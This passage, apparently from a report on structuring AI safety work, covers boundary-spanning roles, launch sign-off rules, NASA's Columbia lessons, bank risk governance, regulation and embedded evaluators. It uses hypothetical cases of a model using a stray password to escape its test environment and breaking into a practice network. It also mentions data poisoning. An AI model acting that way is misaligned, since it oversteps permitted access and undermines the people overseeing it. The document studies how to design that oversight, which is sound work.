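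Meta used a version of this argument when it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about 20 people who assessed possible harms from new products. According to CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, a spokesman said the work was "more of a priority than ever" and that most of the former members were now doing it on other teams. The reasoning is plausible, since 20 people could not follow every product at a company of Meta's size. But Meta did not guarantee the members jobs, which is odd if their work had become a higher priority.

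None of these sources measures whether builders fix safety problems faster when no central group exists. The argument is most convincing for faults that lie within one team's part of a product and have a known fix, such as a chatbot instruction that reveals a customer's address. It is weaker for dangers that arise between teams and for fixes that would delay the team's own launch.

A company can get much of the benefit of dispersing safety work without giving up central responsibility. Builders can test and repair their own parts while one person, whose pay does not depend on the launch, is responsible for the finished system. A deployer with ten employees may have to share out the safety work, but it can still assign one of them to test the whole product before customers use it.

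## People who connect safety, security and engineering teams

A person responsible for the safety of a whole system still depends on what other teams tell them. The security engineers may know about a weakness that the alignment researchers don't, and the training engineers may have changed the model since either group last tested it. Organization researchers use the term boundary spanner for someone who carries information and requests between groups with different knowledge, language or goals. A company can appoint people to do this work, but some of them don't do it, and many other people do it without a formal title.

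### Filtering, coordinating and lobbying

*The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice*, by Levina and Vaast, cites an early attempt to define the role, a 1977 paper by Aldrich and Herker that gave boundary spanners two functions. They process information, which includes deciding what outside news deserves their colleagues' attention, and they represent their group to outsiders. Filtering saves colleagues a lot of time, but it also gives the spanner power, because colleagues may never learn what the spanner left out.

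Michael Tushman wrote about such roles in industrial research from 1977 onward. He and his coauthors studied gatekeepers, who have strong connections both to their own colleagues and to experts elsewhere, and need both to bring outside knowledge into their unit. *Characteristics and External Orientations of Boundary Spanning Individuals* (Tushman and Scanlan, 1981) found that these people's characteristics depended on their unit's work and on which boundary they spanned. Someone who connects training engineers with security staff well may therefore be less suited to connecting training engineers with alignment researchers. The study also found that the roles overlapped substantially, so the same few people may end up filling several of them.

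Gatekeepers help only some projects. *External Communication and Project Performance* compared projects with and without gatekeepers in one research and development organization. Gatekeepers were a useful link only when the task was local, meaning that the organization's own methods and terms defined the problem. When specialists everywhere would have understood the task the same way, projects did best if their members talked to outsiders directly. Katz and Tushman (1979) also found, in a study of 61 projects in an industrial laboratory, that the best communication channel depended on the work.

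A go-between is more useful for explaining an AI developer's own reward functions, internal tools and access rules, which are known mainly to the people who work with them, than for explaining published research. An alignment researcher can probably read a published paper on jailbreaks without help.

Knowing things is also only part of the job. Ancona and Caldwell (1992), in *Bridging the Boundary*, interviewed 38 managers of new-product teams at high-technology companies, examined logs from two of the teams, and collected questionnaires from members of 45 others. They distinguished three kinds of outside contact:

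- scouting, or looking around for general information about markets and technology
- coordinating, or arranging work with other groups and getting their feedback
- lobbying, or trying to shape the views of top management

Some teams specialized in one of these, some did several, and some kept to themselves. Performance depended on the kind of contact as well as the amount. In the 2005 talk *X Teams*, Ancona said that high-performing teams combined all three and scouted early.

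Success may also have made lobbying easier, since executives like to hear from teams that are doing well. Ancona and Caldwell describe cycles in which outside contact, internal work and performance improve together, which makes cause hard to separate from effect. *Effects of Champion Behavior, Team Potency, and External Communication Activities* has the advantage of measuring performance a year later. It covered 41 product innovations in 13 organizations, and each innovation had a champion who promoted it. The champions' behavior predicted their teams' later performance, and the link ran through coordinating, scouting and the team's confidence in itself.

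A safety team that only gathers information can know every published attack and still have no effect on a launch. It also needs people who will arrange for the training team to hand over a test version by a set date and persuade an executive to pay for the computing time.

### Three readings of one result

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 100 software tasks in a closed test environment. In three of them, the model finds a password that someone left in a file and uses it to reach a server outside the environment.

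The security engineer sees a break-in that an attacker might learn to trigger at will, and wants to change the password and close the route today.

The alignment researcher wants to know why the model did it. The model may have understood that the server was off limits, or treated the password as one more tool. The researcher wants to leave everything as it is for a week, because closing the route would remove the chance to find out.

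The training engineer thinks the test was badly built. Someone left a password in a file, and the model finished the task, as training had rewarded it for doing. The engineer wants to delete the file, repeat the test and get on with a training run that costs money every hour.

Each of them has noticed something that matters. How a go-between should respond depends on the kind of disagreement, and *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) offers a way to sort these. It describes three boundaries of increasing complexity, each of which takes a more demanding process to cross.

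At a syntactic boundary, the groups share a vocabulary, so someone only has to transfer the information. The three colleagues need to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, what permissions the model had and where the logs are, all of which could go on a form.

A semantic boundary exists when teams use the same words to mean different things, so someone has to translate. When a security engineer says a problem is "fixed", they probably mean that the password no longer works. An alignment researcher would mean that the model has stopped trying such things, and a training engineer may mean that the model passes the test. All three could leave a meeting thinking they agree when each means something different.

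At a pragmatic boundary, the groups understand one another but want different things. They have to change what they know and how they work, and usually each gives something up. In this case, the security engineer could change the real password at once and put a fake one in an isolated copy of the environment. The alignment researcher could study the model there, but for three days instead of a week. The training engineer could save the current version of the model, so the run can return to it, and add the scenario to the tests for later versions.

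A boundary spanner can propose that bargain, and someone who understands all three jobs is more likely to think of it. But if the training engineer refuses, the spanner can't impose it, and someone with more authority has to decide. A company that appoints a liaison to forward reports has addressed only the easiest of Carlile's three boundaries.

### Why some appointed spanners fail

Levina and Vaast each spent months inside a different organization. One concluded that appointing people to span boundaries had only created obstacles, while the other saw an appointed person make the arrangement work. They compared their notes to find out why the outcomes differed.

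The successful case was at Insura, a pseudonym for a French insurance business with about 4,000 employees. Its sales agents thought headquarters did not understand their work, and they ignored the posters the marketing department designed for them. The general manager appointed Dominique, who had spent 20 years in sales and five in information technology, to build an internal website for both groups. His background seemed ideal, but he built the site without consulting the agents, and for six months they used it for little except reporting their sales.

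When Dominique saw the usage records, he set out to visit about 40 local teams. The agents remembered him as a successful salesman and told him frankly what was wrong. He added a page where they could ask headquarters questions, and he and the department heads made answering them part of six people's jobs. Each answer had to fit in two paragraphs and appear within 24 hours. Use grew, and Dominique could gradually step back.

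The other case was a website project that a consulting firm, Eserve, carried out for a publisher, Pubco. The two firms appointed four people to manage the relationship, and at first none of them connected anyone. Eserve's senior consultant said his job was to represent the client, but that he would always represent his own team's needs. He and his project manager dismissed the planning documents from Pubco's coordinator, Maya, as "useless pieces of paper" and didn't pass them on.

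The relationship improved when junior consultants began working directly with Pubco's staff. The consultants came to doubt the strategic value of the plan their firm had recommended, and they told their counterparts so, at some risk to their careers. The counterparts reported this to Maya, as the procedure required, and she reprimanded the consultants for going outside the chain of command. An AI company could easily reprimand an evaluator in the same way for mentioning a worry to a training engineer over lunch.

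From the two cases, Levina and Vaast derived three conditions that a person must meet to span a boundary in practice:

- Both groups accept the person as a participant in their work, even if only at its edge.
- Both accept the person as someone who can negotiate on behalf of others.
- The person wants to do it, usually because it will help their standing or career.

Dominique had the background for the job from the start, but he began to meet the conditions only when he went out to the teams. Maya never won acceptance at Eserve, and Eserve's senior consultant did not want to represent Pubco. Levina and Vaast call the conditions necessary but not sufficient. They drew them from these same two cases, so the examples here don't test the conditions on new ones. The conditions are still a sensible check on a candidate. A famous alignment researcher may be qualified in every other way but not want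 to spend half the week on other people's problems. Levina and Vaast suggest that a less distinguished person is sometimes the better choice, if both groups will still take that person seriously as a negotiator.

Appointing the wrong person can be worse than appointing nobody, because that person can use the title to keep others apart. Eserve's managers said a firewall prevented them from giving Pubco access to the project's files, although Eserve had solved that problem before and soon solved it again. Companies should not make the person they appoint the only permitted channel between teams.

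Shared documents can also help connect teams. Researchers use the term "boundary object" for something that several groups use for their own purposes but all recognize as the same thing. Insura's headquarters intended both the question page and the posters for the agents, but only the question page became a boundary object. At Eserve, written descriptions of how customers would use the website worked well between the consultants and the client. But Eserve's own graphic designers, who joined late and had little contact with Pubco, could not understand the descriptions and sometimes threw them away.

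The password scenario could serve as a boundary object at an AI developer. The security engineer would see it as an attack route, the alignment researcher as an experiment, and the training engineer as a test that later versions of the model must pass. It will probably work better if all three help write it.

### Champions in security and responsible AI

Security champions are also boundary spanners, because they work in a product team and keep in touch with the central security group. In *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion*, Jaatun and Cruzes (2021) compare security tasks to an innovation, which a busy team will not adopt unless one of its members promotes it.

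*Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 73 security champions at Visma, a large Norwegian software company, and interviewed 11 people. Champions who had volunteered differed from those assigned by managers in their motivation and in the tasks they described. The company had trouble introducing champions to the role, training them and communicating with them. A manager who wants a champion in every team will probably have to assign some, and they may not behave like the volunteers.

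Some people do this work without being appointed. In the interviews for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 15 participants agreed that developers specialize in particular security features, and two disagreed. Colleagues go to these specialists, or "lighthouses", for help. Most learn the subject because it interests them. A company looking for champions could start by asking its developers whom they already consult.

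The recurring problems are mostly organizational. Conference slides from cryptovision (2025), a security company, list problems researchers have found, including a lack of management support, conflicting duties, too little time and no way for champions to talk to one another. *Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues, 2023) notes that few studies have examined security measures for developers inside real organizations. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues say little is known about how effective champions are, and the BSIMM survey could not settle the question.

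Research on responsible AI gives a better picture of these people's daily work. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners and held workshops with 12, six of whom they had already interviewed. The 23 participants came from 17 companies and included data scientists, designers and product managers.

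Much of their work was translation in Carlile's sense. Data scientists tended to judge fairness by a model's output, while designers and product managers thought about the people using it. One product manager turned regular staff meetings into joint evaluation sessions, where the whole team reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives for each use of the product. A data scientist at a healthcare company worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained each fairness measure through a realistic case.

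Others attached their work to something that already had authority, a tactic that Deng, Yildirim and colleagues call piggybacking. One data scientist had written a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. But every product team already had to complete a privacy questionnaire before launch, so the data scientist's group added fairness questions to it. Teams then had to answer them, and people from elsewhere in the company began asking to work on fairness.

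Piggybacking is clever and worth considering for a safety specialist with no authority. But the data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted senior managers to provide proper resources. A product manager who scored features from 1 to 10 found that engineers disliked getting low scores, but other participants worried that such scores leave out much of what fairness means.

The participants described their own efforts, and the researchers did not measure whether any product became fairer. Most participants had chosen to work on fairness, so the study offers little evidence about people whose companies assign them to such a role.

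Companies have begun to create formal jobs for people who connect teams working on AI in general. For *Driving AI Adoption*, Markic (2025) interviewed people about "AI managers", who bring technical, business and regulatory staff together to help their companies adopt AI. Markic concludes that success depends on matching boundary objects with boundary activities. In practice, this probably means that teams need both shared documents and meetings in which they work on them. Because an AI manager's main task is to get AI adopted, a company should hesitate before also relying on that person to pass on reasons for delay.

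### A role description

None of these studies tests a complete role description, but together they suggest what one should contain. The table is for a person who connects the training, alignment and security teams at a developer. Its numbers are judgments that a company should adjust after a few months.

| Term | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Time | Half the working week, agreed in writing with the manager of the other half |
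| Standing | A regular place in each team's planning meetings, and some real work in each, such as helping with an evaluation or reviewing a change to the training code |
| Access | Training logs, test results and incident reports as soon as the teams have them, but not secret test questions or investigations of employees |
| Authority | May settle test dates and the form of reports, and may take a dispute to a named executive |
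| Performance | A manager outside the launch organization decides on pay and promotion after hearing from all the teams |
| Rotation | Twelve to 18 months, with a suitable job to return to |
| Backup | A second person who attends some of the meetings and can take over at short notice |

The exception for test questions matters because the spanner spends so much time with the trainers. Even a careful person might accidentally reveal something about them when a trainer asks whether a planned change is a good idea. The description should also name the outside evaluators the spanner may speak with and say what the spanner may tell them, since a misunderstanding could get the person fired.

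A champion in a product team can do a smaller version of this role in perhaps half a day to a day each week. At a company that deploys AI, the champion might connect the product team with security, legal and customer-support staff, and would need access to customers' complaints instead of training logs.

### What the role costs

Overload is the most predictable problem for spanners, because every team they join adds meetings and messages while their original job rarely shrinks. Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* recommends starting with a narrow scope, agreeing on an amount of time, and regularly asking champions whether the role still works for them. Champions who have lost interest should be free to leave. Forrester sells advice on such programs, but these steps are easy to try. The agreed time will help little unless the champion's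 manager also takes some work away.

Divided loyalty is harder to remedy. Levina and Vaast cite research that links the conflicting demands on boundary spanners to stress and burnout. Some people escape the discomfort by choosing a side, and in an AI company they will be tempted to choose the one that controls promotion. The embedded risk managers whom Kaplan and Mikes described faced the same danger. Letting an outside manager set the spanner's pay reduces the temptation. Asking every team about the spanner's work also helps, because the security engineers will probably find a spanner who has drifted toward the trainers less useful. One published suggestion is to split the conflicting roles among several people, but Eserve and Pubco had four people in such roles, and that alone did not connect the two firms.

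Spanners also do a lot of extra, unpaid work. An engineer in Deng, Yildirim and colleagues' study used spare time to write a short course on fairness for coworkers, and it became standard material for new employees. Such work did not count in most participants' annual evaluations. Colleagues underestimated it too. When a designer scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already held one and gotten the answer.

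Teams sometimes value the people who connect them to outsiders. Marrone (2004), in *Cutting Across Team Boundaries*, studied 171 business students in 27 consulting teams and found that members who dealt with clients or looked for outside information received high ratings from their peers for leadership and contribution. Those students brought back things their teams wanted. Someone who connects safety and engineering teams often brings a reason to delay, so ratings from the team building the product would be unfair on their own. The company should include the connecting work in the person's formal goals and give credit for specific results, such as a test that two teams now share or a dispute that they settled before launch.

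Another problem is that everyone comes to depend on a spanner who does the job well. If that person resigns two weeks before a launch, the teams may find that nobody else knows whom to ask or what they last agreed. Replacements can be hard to find. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025) and identified a shortage of skilled staff as one obstacle to secure development. Some spanners may also prefer to remain indispensable, because they would lose influence if others learned to do the job.

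A backup and a record of agreements reduce this dependence, and rotating the role forces the company to test both. The spanner should also introduce people to one another and then let them talk on their own, as Dominique eventually did at Insura. If the security engineer still can't call the alignment researcher directly after a year, the company should check whether the spanner is keeping the two teams apart.

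## Reporting lines and the power to stop a launch

A go-between can sometimes find a compromise that every team accepts. When no such compromise exists, somebody has to decide, and if the company hasn't chosen that person in advance, the decision will probably fall to whoever controls the launch date.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, its evaluators report that the model broke into a practice company network in four of 50 attempts. The previous version never succeeded. The head of product replies that a filter will block requests for cyberattacks, but nobody has tested the filter with the new model. The evaluators want ten days to test it, and a competitor plans to launch next week.

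### Four kinds of authority

What happens on Thursday depends on the power that the head of evaluations holds.

| Power | What the head of evaluations can do | What happens if that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Advise the head of product to wait | The model launches |
| Right to escalate | Take the dispute to the chief executive | The model launches |
| Veto | Forbid the launch | The model launches |
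| Required sign-off | Withhold a signature that the launch needs | The model does not launch |

A recommendation is enough for small matters, such as the wording of a warning to users. It is a weak way to stop a launch, because following it would make the head of product miss a date that their own performance depends on.

A right to escalate brings in someone who can weigh the interests of the whole company, but people have to be willing to use it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons people keep safety concerns to themselves, including oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. The company also has to say whether the launch waits for an answer. If it doesn't wait, the product might launch before the chief executive reads the evaluators'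 message.

A veto and a required sign-off both stop a launch if the head of evaluations objects, but only a required sign-off stops it if that person says nothing, perhaps because the model arrived late or the one employee who understands the test is ill. Requiring sign-off therefore gives the builders a reason to hand over the model early. But harmless launches then need a signature too, and someone who signs 40 forms a month will stop reading them. It makes sense to require sign-off only for new models and for changes that add serious capabilities, such as letting a model run programs on a customer's computers.

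Neither the power to stop a launch nor the power to overrule that decision should be absolute. The head of evaluations understands the test better than the chief executive does, but may know little about how a delay would affect customers, and can also misjudge the danger. Somebody has to be able to overrule a decision to stop a launch, but it should be difficult to do so quietly.

### Writing the rule down

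The table gives a starting point for a developer. Its numbers are judgments, and a company should adjust them after the first few disputes.

| Question | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Who may delay a launch? | The head of evaluations, the head of security or a named deputy of either |
| For how long? | Ten working days, and longer only with new evidence |
| Who may overrule? | The chief executive, after hearing both sides in the same meeting |
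| Within what time? | Two working days, during which the launch stays on hold |
| Who else must know? | The board's risk committee, before any launch that goes ahead over an objection |
| What record does the company keep? | The test results, both arguments, the decision, the reasons and a date for reviewing the outcome |

The launch has to stay on hold until the chief executive answers; otherwise, the chief executive could settle the dispute by ignoring it. The ten-day limit protects the builders from a reviewer who always wants one more test. Telling the board matters because the chief executive usually wants the launch too. The deciding body's membership varies among AI companies, but the same questions apply to all of them.

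Two days is too long when a model in training or in internal use has started attacking other systems. For that case, the company needs a separate rule that lets the engineer on duty pause the run at once and explain afterwards.

The review date is easy to leave out. If ten delays in a row turn up nothing, the evaluators may be objecting too readily, although a test that finds no fault is not necessarily wasted. The board should also know if the chief executive overrules four objections and two prove right.

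### Safety staff who depended on the Space Shuttle program

Such a rule may be useless if the people with the power to stop a launch lack the means to use it. NASA's experience with the Space Shuttle is the best-documented example.

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

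NASA already required its headquarters safety office to sign the certificate that declared each shuttle ready to fly. But the shuttle program paid for most of its own safety oversight by buying services from NASA's centers, and its budget affected how much it could buy. The board wrote that programs therefore "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the center, the program and headquarters at different stages, and had to independently assess the chief's own work.

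The safety staff also couldn't do detailed analyses independently. In meetings they had to either approve the engineers' work or argue against people who almost always had more information. Safety staff were in the groups that handled the foam strike during Columbia's flight, but they were largely silent.

Some engineers did raise the alarm and asked for pictures of the damaged area, but program managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought managers should instead have had to show that the shuttle was safe. A required sign-off puts that burden on managers, but only if the person signing can order evidence such as the pictures.

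NASA had received similar warnings for 17 years. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff still depended on other programs and centers for money. Congress's auditors criticized this funding arrangement in 1990, and in 1999 a team that NASA had set up found that the safety organization was not independent enough. NASA's leaders had evidently been satisfied with having an independent safety office on the organization chart.

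The board recommended two changes. Headquarters should fund the safety office and give it direct authority over everyone who worked on shuttle safety. NASA should also create an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to do the following:

- set the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them
- decide which events counted as anomalies
- analyze hazards across the whole shuttle
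- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch

The power over waivers may be the most useful of these for an AI developer to copy. The shuttle had 4,222 components or functions whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal. A developer makes the same mistake if it lets the team that wants to launch waive a capability limit.

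The board based its proposal partly on organizations with better records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its technical authority was separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and its director served for at least eight years, which would make it harder to remove the director for an unpopular decision. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checked Air Force rockets, reported a launch failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the board chose organizations it already considered successful, and the Air Force and commercial customers may have flown different rockets with different budgets.

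The Navy's technical authority consisted of engineers who were themselves responsible for safety requirements, unlike a safety department that only inspects other people's work. At NASA, the board found that safety engineering was too far from mainstream engineering to have much effect on designs. Independence from the program's budget was supposed to come with more engineering knowledge.

### What NASA did next

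NASA created independent engineering capacity and flew the shuttle again in July 2005, according to the website BTW Media. An outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations the board wanted carried out before that flight. The shuttle then lost another large piece of foam, from a different part of the tank.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch until engineers had redesigned another area of foam. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them, and the flight went well. The two had put their objections on record but had not appealed, because the crew could have taken shelter on the International Space Station if the foam had damaged the shuttle.

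One good flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. But the two officials had the standing to say no, the person who overruled them was identifiable, and everyone knew what they had disagreed about. None of that was true of the foam strike on Columbia. The officials didn't appeal because they thought the launch risked losing a shuttle, but that the crew had a way to survive. An AI developer facing a disputed launch could similarly ask whether, if the evaluators are right, it can withdraw the model before it does serious harm. It can do so for a model that customers reach through its servers, but not for one whose weights it has published.

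### Specialists who work locally and answer to the center

Giving headquarters the power to stop a launch helps only if people there hear about the problem. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, addresses this difficulty in *Organising for Safety* (2019). He argues that decentralized companies let profit and production take precedence over safety. The manager of a local business answers for its output, and so does everyone who reports to that manager.

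Hopkins's remedy is to keep specialists in the local business but have them answer to a central function. Safety Solutions quotes him as saying that its head would be a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to set and impose the company's practices. BP adopted a similar structure after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010. It put staff from a new central safety division into its operating businesses and gave them authority to intervene in those businesses' technical work.

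For an AI developer, this is the hybrid structure in which evaluators report primarily to the head of evaluations. If the training manager tells an evaluator to leave a result out of a report, the evaluator can take the matter to the head of evaluations.

Hopkins also makes a stronger claim, quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019), that an organization's culture is "determined to a large extent by its organisational structure". The Columbia board was less optimistic. It recommended structural change as the option most likely to work, but it also said that culture can persist through reorganizations. Some of Boeing's representatives still answered to their old supervisors after the company redrew its organization chart, which is a reason to side with the board. Hopkins also reasons mostly from case studies, and companies that have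 had disasters attract more study than decentralized companies that haven't.

### Evidence from banks

Banks provide the closest thing to quantitative evidence on reporting lines. Many have chief risk officers and disclose who those officers are, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis tested all the banks at about the same time.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk function. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives or its board's risk committee met often. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with less exposure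 to extreme losses in the next.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines more directly in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. During the crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board of directors had higher stock returns and returns on equity than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly did not predict better performance.

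Both results link a strong risk officer to better performance, but neither shows that hiring one makes a bank safer. A cautious chief executive might appoint a powerful risk officer and also refuse to buy risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well anyway. Using an earlier score to predict later losses rules out the losses having caused the score, but a cautious chief executive could still explain both.

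The outcomes in these studies also differ from those that matter most in AI. Stock returns measure how a bank's owners fared, but a developer could release a model that harms the public and still reward its shareholders. A risk officer who protects the company therefore won't necessarily protect the public. The studies are a reason to take the rank and pay of the head of safety seriously, but they are only a weak reason to have that person report to the board rather than to the chief executive, and Hopkins recommends the chief executive.

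### Three lines and an internal auditor

Someone also has to check whether the safety function is doing its job. In the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes and many banks use, the managers who run the business are responsible for the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

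Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, applied the three lines model to them in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of their AI models, a risk team would support and challenge them, and internal audit would tell the board whether the arrangement worked. Schuett expects this structure to expose gaps in coverage and help the board oversee management.

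In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett adds that auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Perhaps three months after the dispute over Thursday's launch, an auditor would ask whether the evaluators received the model on time, whether the chief executive heard both sides and whether the record matches what people remember. The auditor wouldn't judge whether four break-ins in 50 attempts was too many.

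The three lines model has well-known problems. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize bad practices. Few auditors know how to inspect a training run, and a developer that hires some may be taking them from its evaluation team. A startup with 30 employees can't staff three lines.

A more serious objection is that the model can give false assurance. Many banks used it before the crisis, and in 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission also found that the banks had blurred responsibilities and that risk officers lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Responsibilities are likely to blur at AI developers too, because alignment researchers both devise training methods and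 test them. It is better to assign those tasks separately than to argue about which line the whole alignment team belongs to.

### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has the most detailed provisions on internal structure. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. This division closely resembles the three lines model.

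The Code also describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the risks, and the executives in charge of research or products are responsible for them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the work. The company must give them all adequate resources. Signatories agree not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but the Code lets them decide who makes that finding and does not give the risk officer a veto.

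California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less structure and more disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company could apparently comply while giving its head of product the final decision on safety, as long as its framework disclosed that arrangement.

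The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly report would come much too late for a quick dispute over a launch.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but, like SB 53, doesn't specify whom the safety team should report to. Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed this provision in July, but the House version lacks it, and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's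 *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

A developer that does only what these rules require will have named some responsible people and published a document, but it will still have to write its own rule for stopping a launch.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes federal legislation that would require every frontier developer to give embedded outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would judge independently whether the company's safety practices are adequate and verify that those practices operate as described.

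The proposal separates the job of finding dangers from the power to stop a launch. Evaluators would inspect, and the government could use a defined administrative process to block a commercial release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports both parts. Lifland expects the judgments to be contested under any process, because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but would rather the government made them than the companies.

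The main argument for working inside the company is that evaluators can catch problems earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound, because someone who sees only the final version can't check which systems an earlier version could reach.

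In a voluntary trial at Anthropic, six evaluators from METR started work in October 2026, and the company has no veto over the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers have some idea of how much they are taking on trust.

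Money is the other difficulty, as it was at NASA. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic because it has many other clients. But the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and the Accenture managers who run the project will want it to continue. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

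In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier essay by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The November outline partly answers that objection, since the government would hold the power to block. Until a law exists, though, a developer can end the arrangement when it likes, and an embedded evaluator who learns of a dangerous result can't stop a launch. A company could fix part of this now by giving outside evaluators the same right as its own head of evaluations to delay a launch for two days while the chief executive responds.

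## Coordinating safety, security and machine-learning staff

An evaluator with the power to delay a launch has to know that something is wrong before using it, and the first sign often reaches someone in another department. Security engineers see the network alarms, alignment researchers read the models' written reasoning, and the machine-learning staff who train the models know which tasks are broken and which behavior the training rewards. An event that looks routine to one of these groups may alarm another.

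### Why the groups miss each other's problems

The three groups have different training. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations about how they protected their machine-learning systems from attack. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. Even so, most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems, according to a summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). Presumably the engineers knew too little about attackers and the responders too little about models. The sample left out startups, and only two organizations built their systems from scratch, so the study describes deployers better than developers.

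According to the same summary, Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 people and found that machine-learning practitioners were not very aware of security and privacy threats, because getting the system to work came first. A similar attitude appears in the title of a 2023 study by Mink and colleagues, *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*.

These studies are partly out of date. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports that the organizations Kumar and colleagues interviewed worried most about poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model performs badly or responds to a hidden signal. In 2020, incident responders had little reason to expect that an intruder might be their company's own model. But researchers still suspect that concern about attacks like poisoning depends on a person's background in security, machine learning and privacy,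 which is the starting hypothesis of *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*.

The groups also suspect different causes when something goes wrong, as in the example of the model that used a stray password. Security engineers look first for an attacker, alignment researchers for a model with the wrong goals, and training engineers for a fault in the task.

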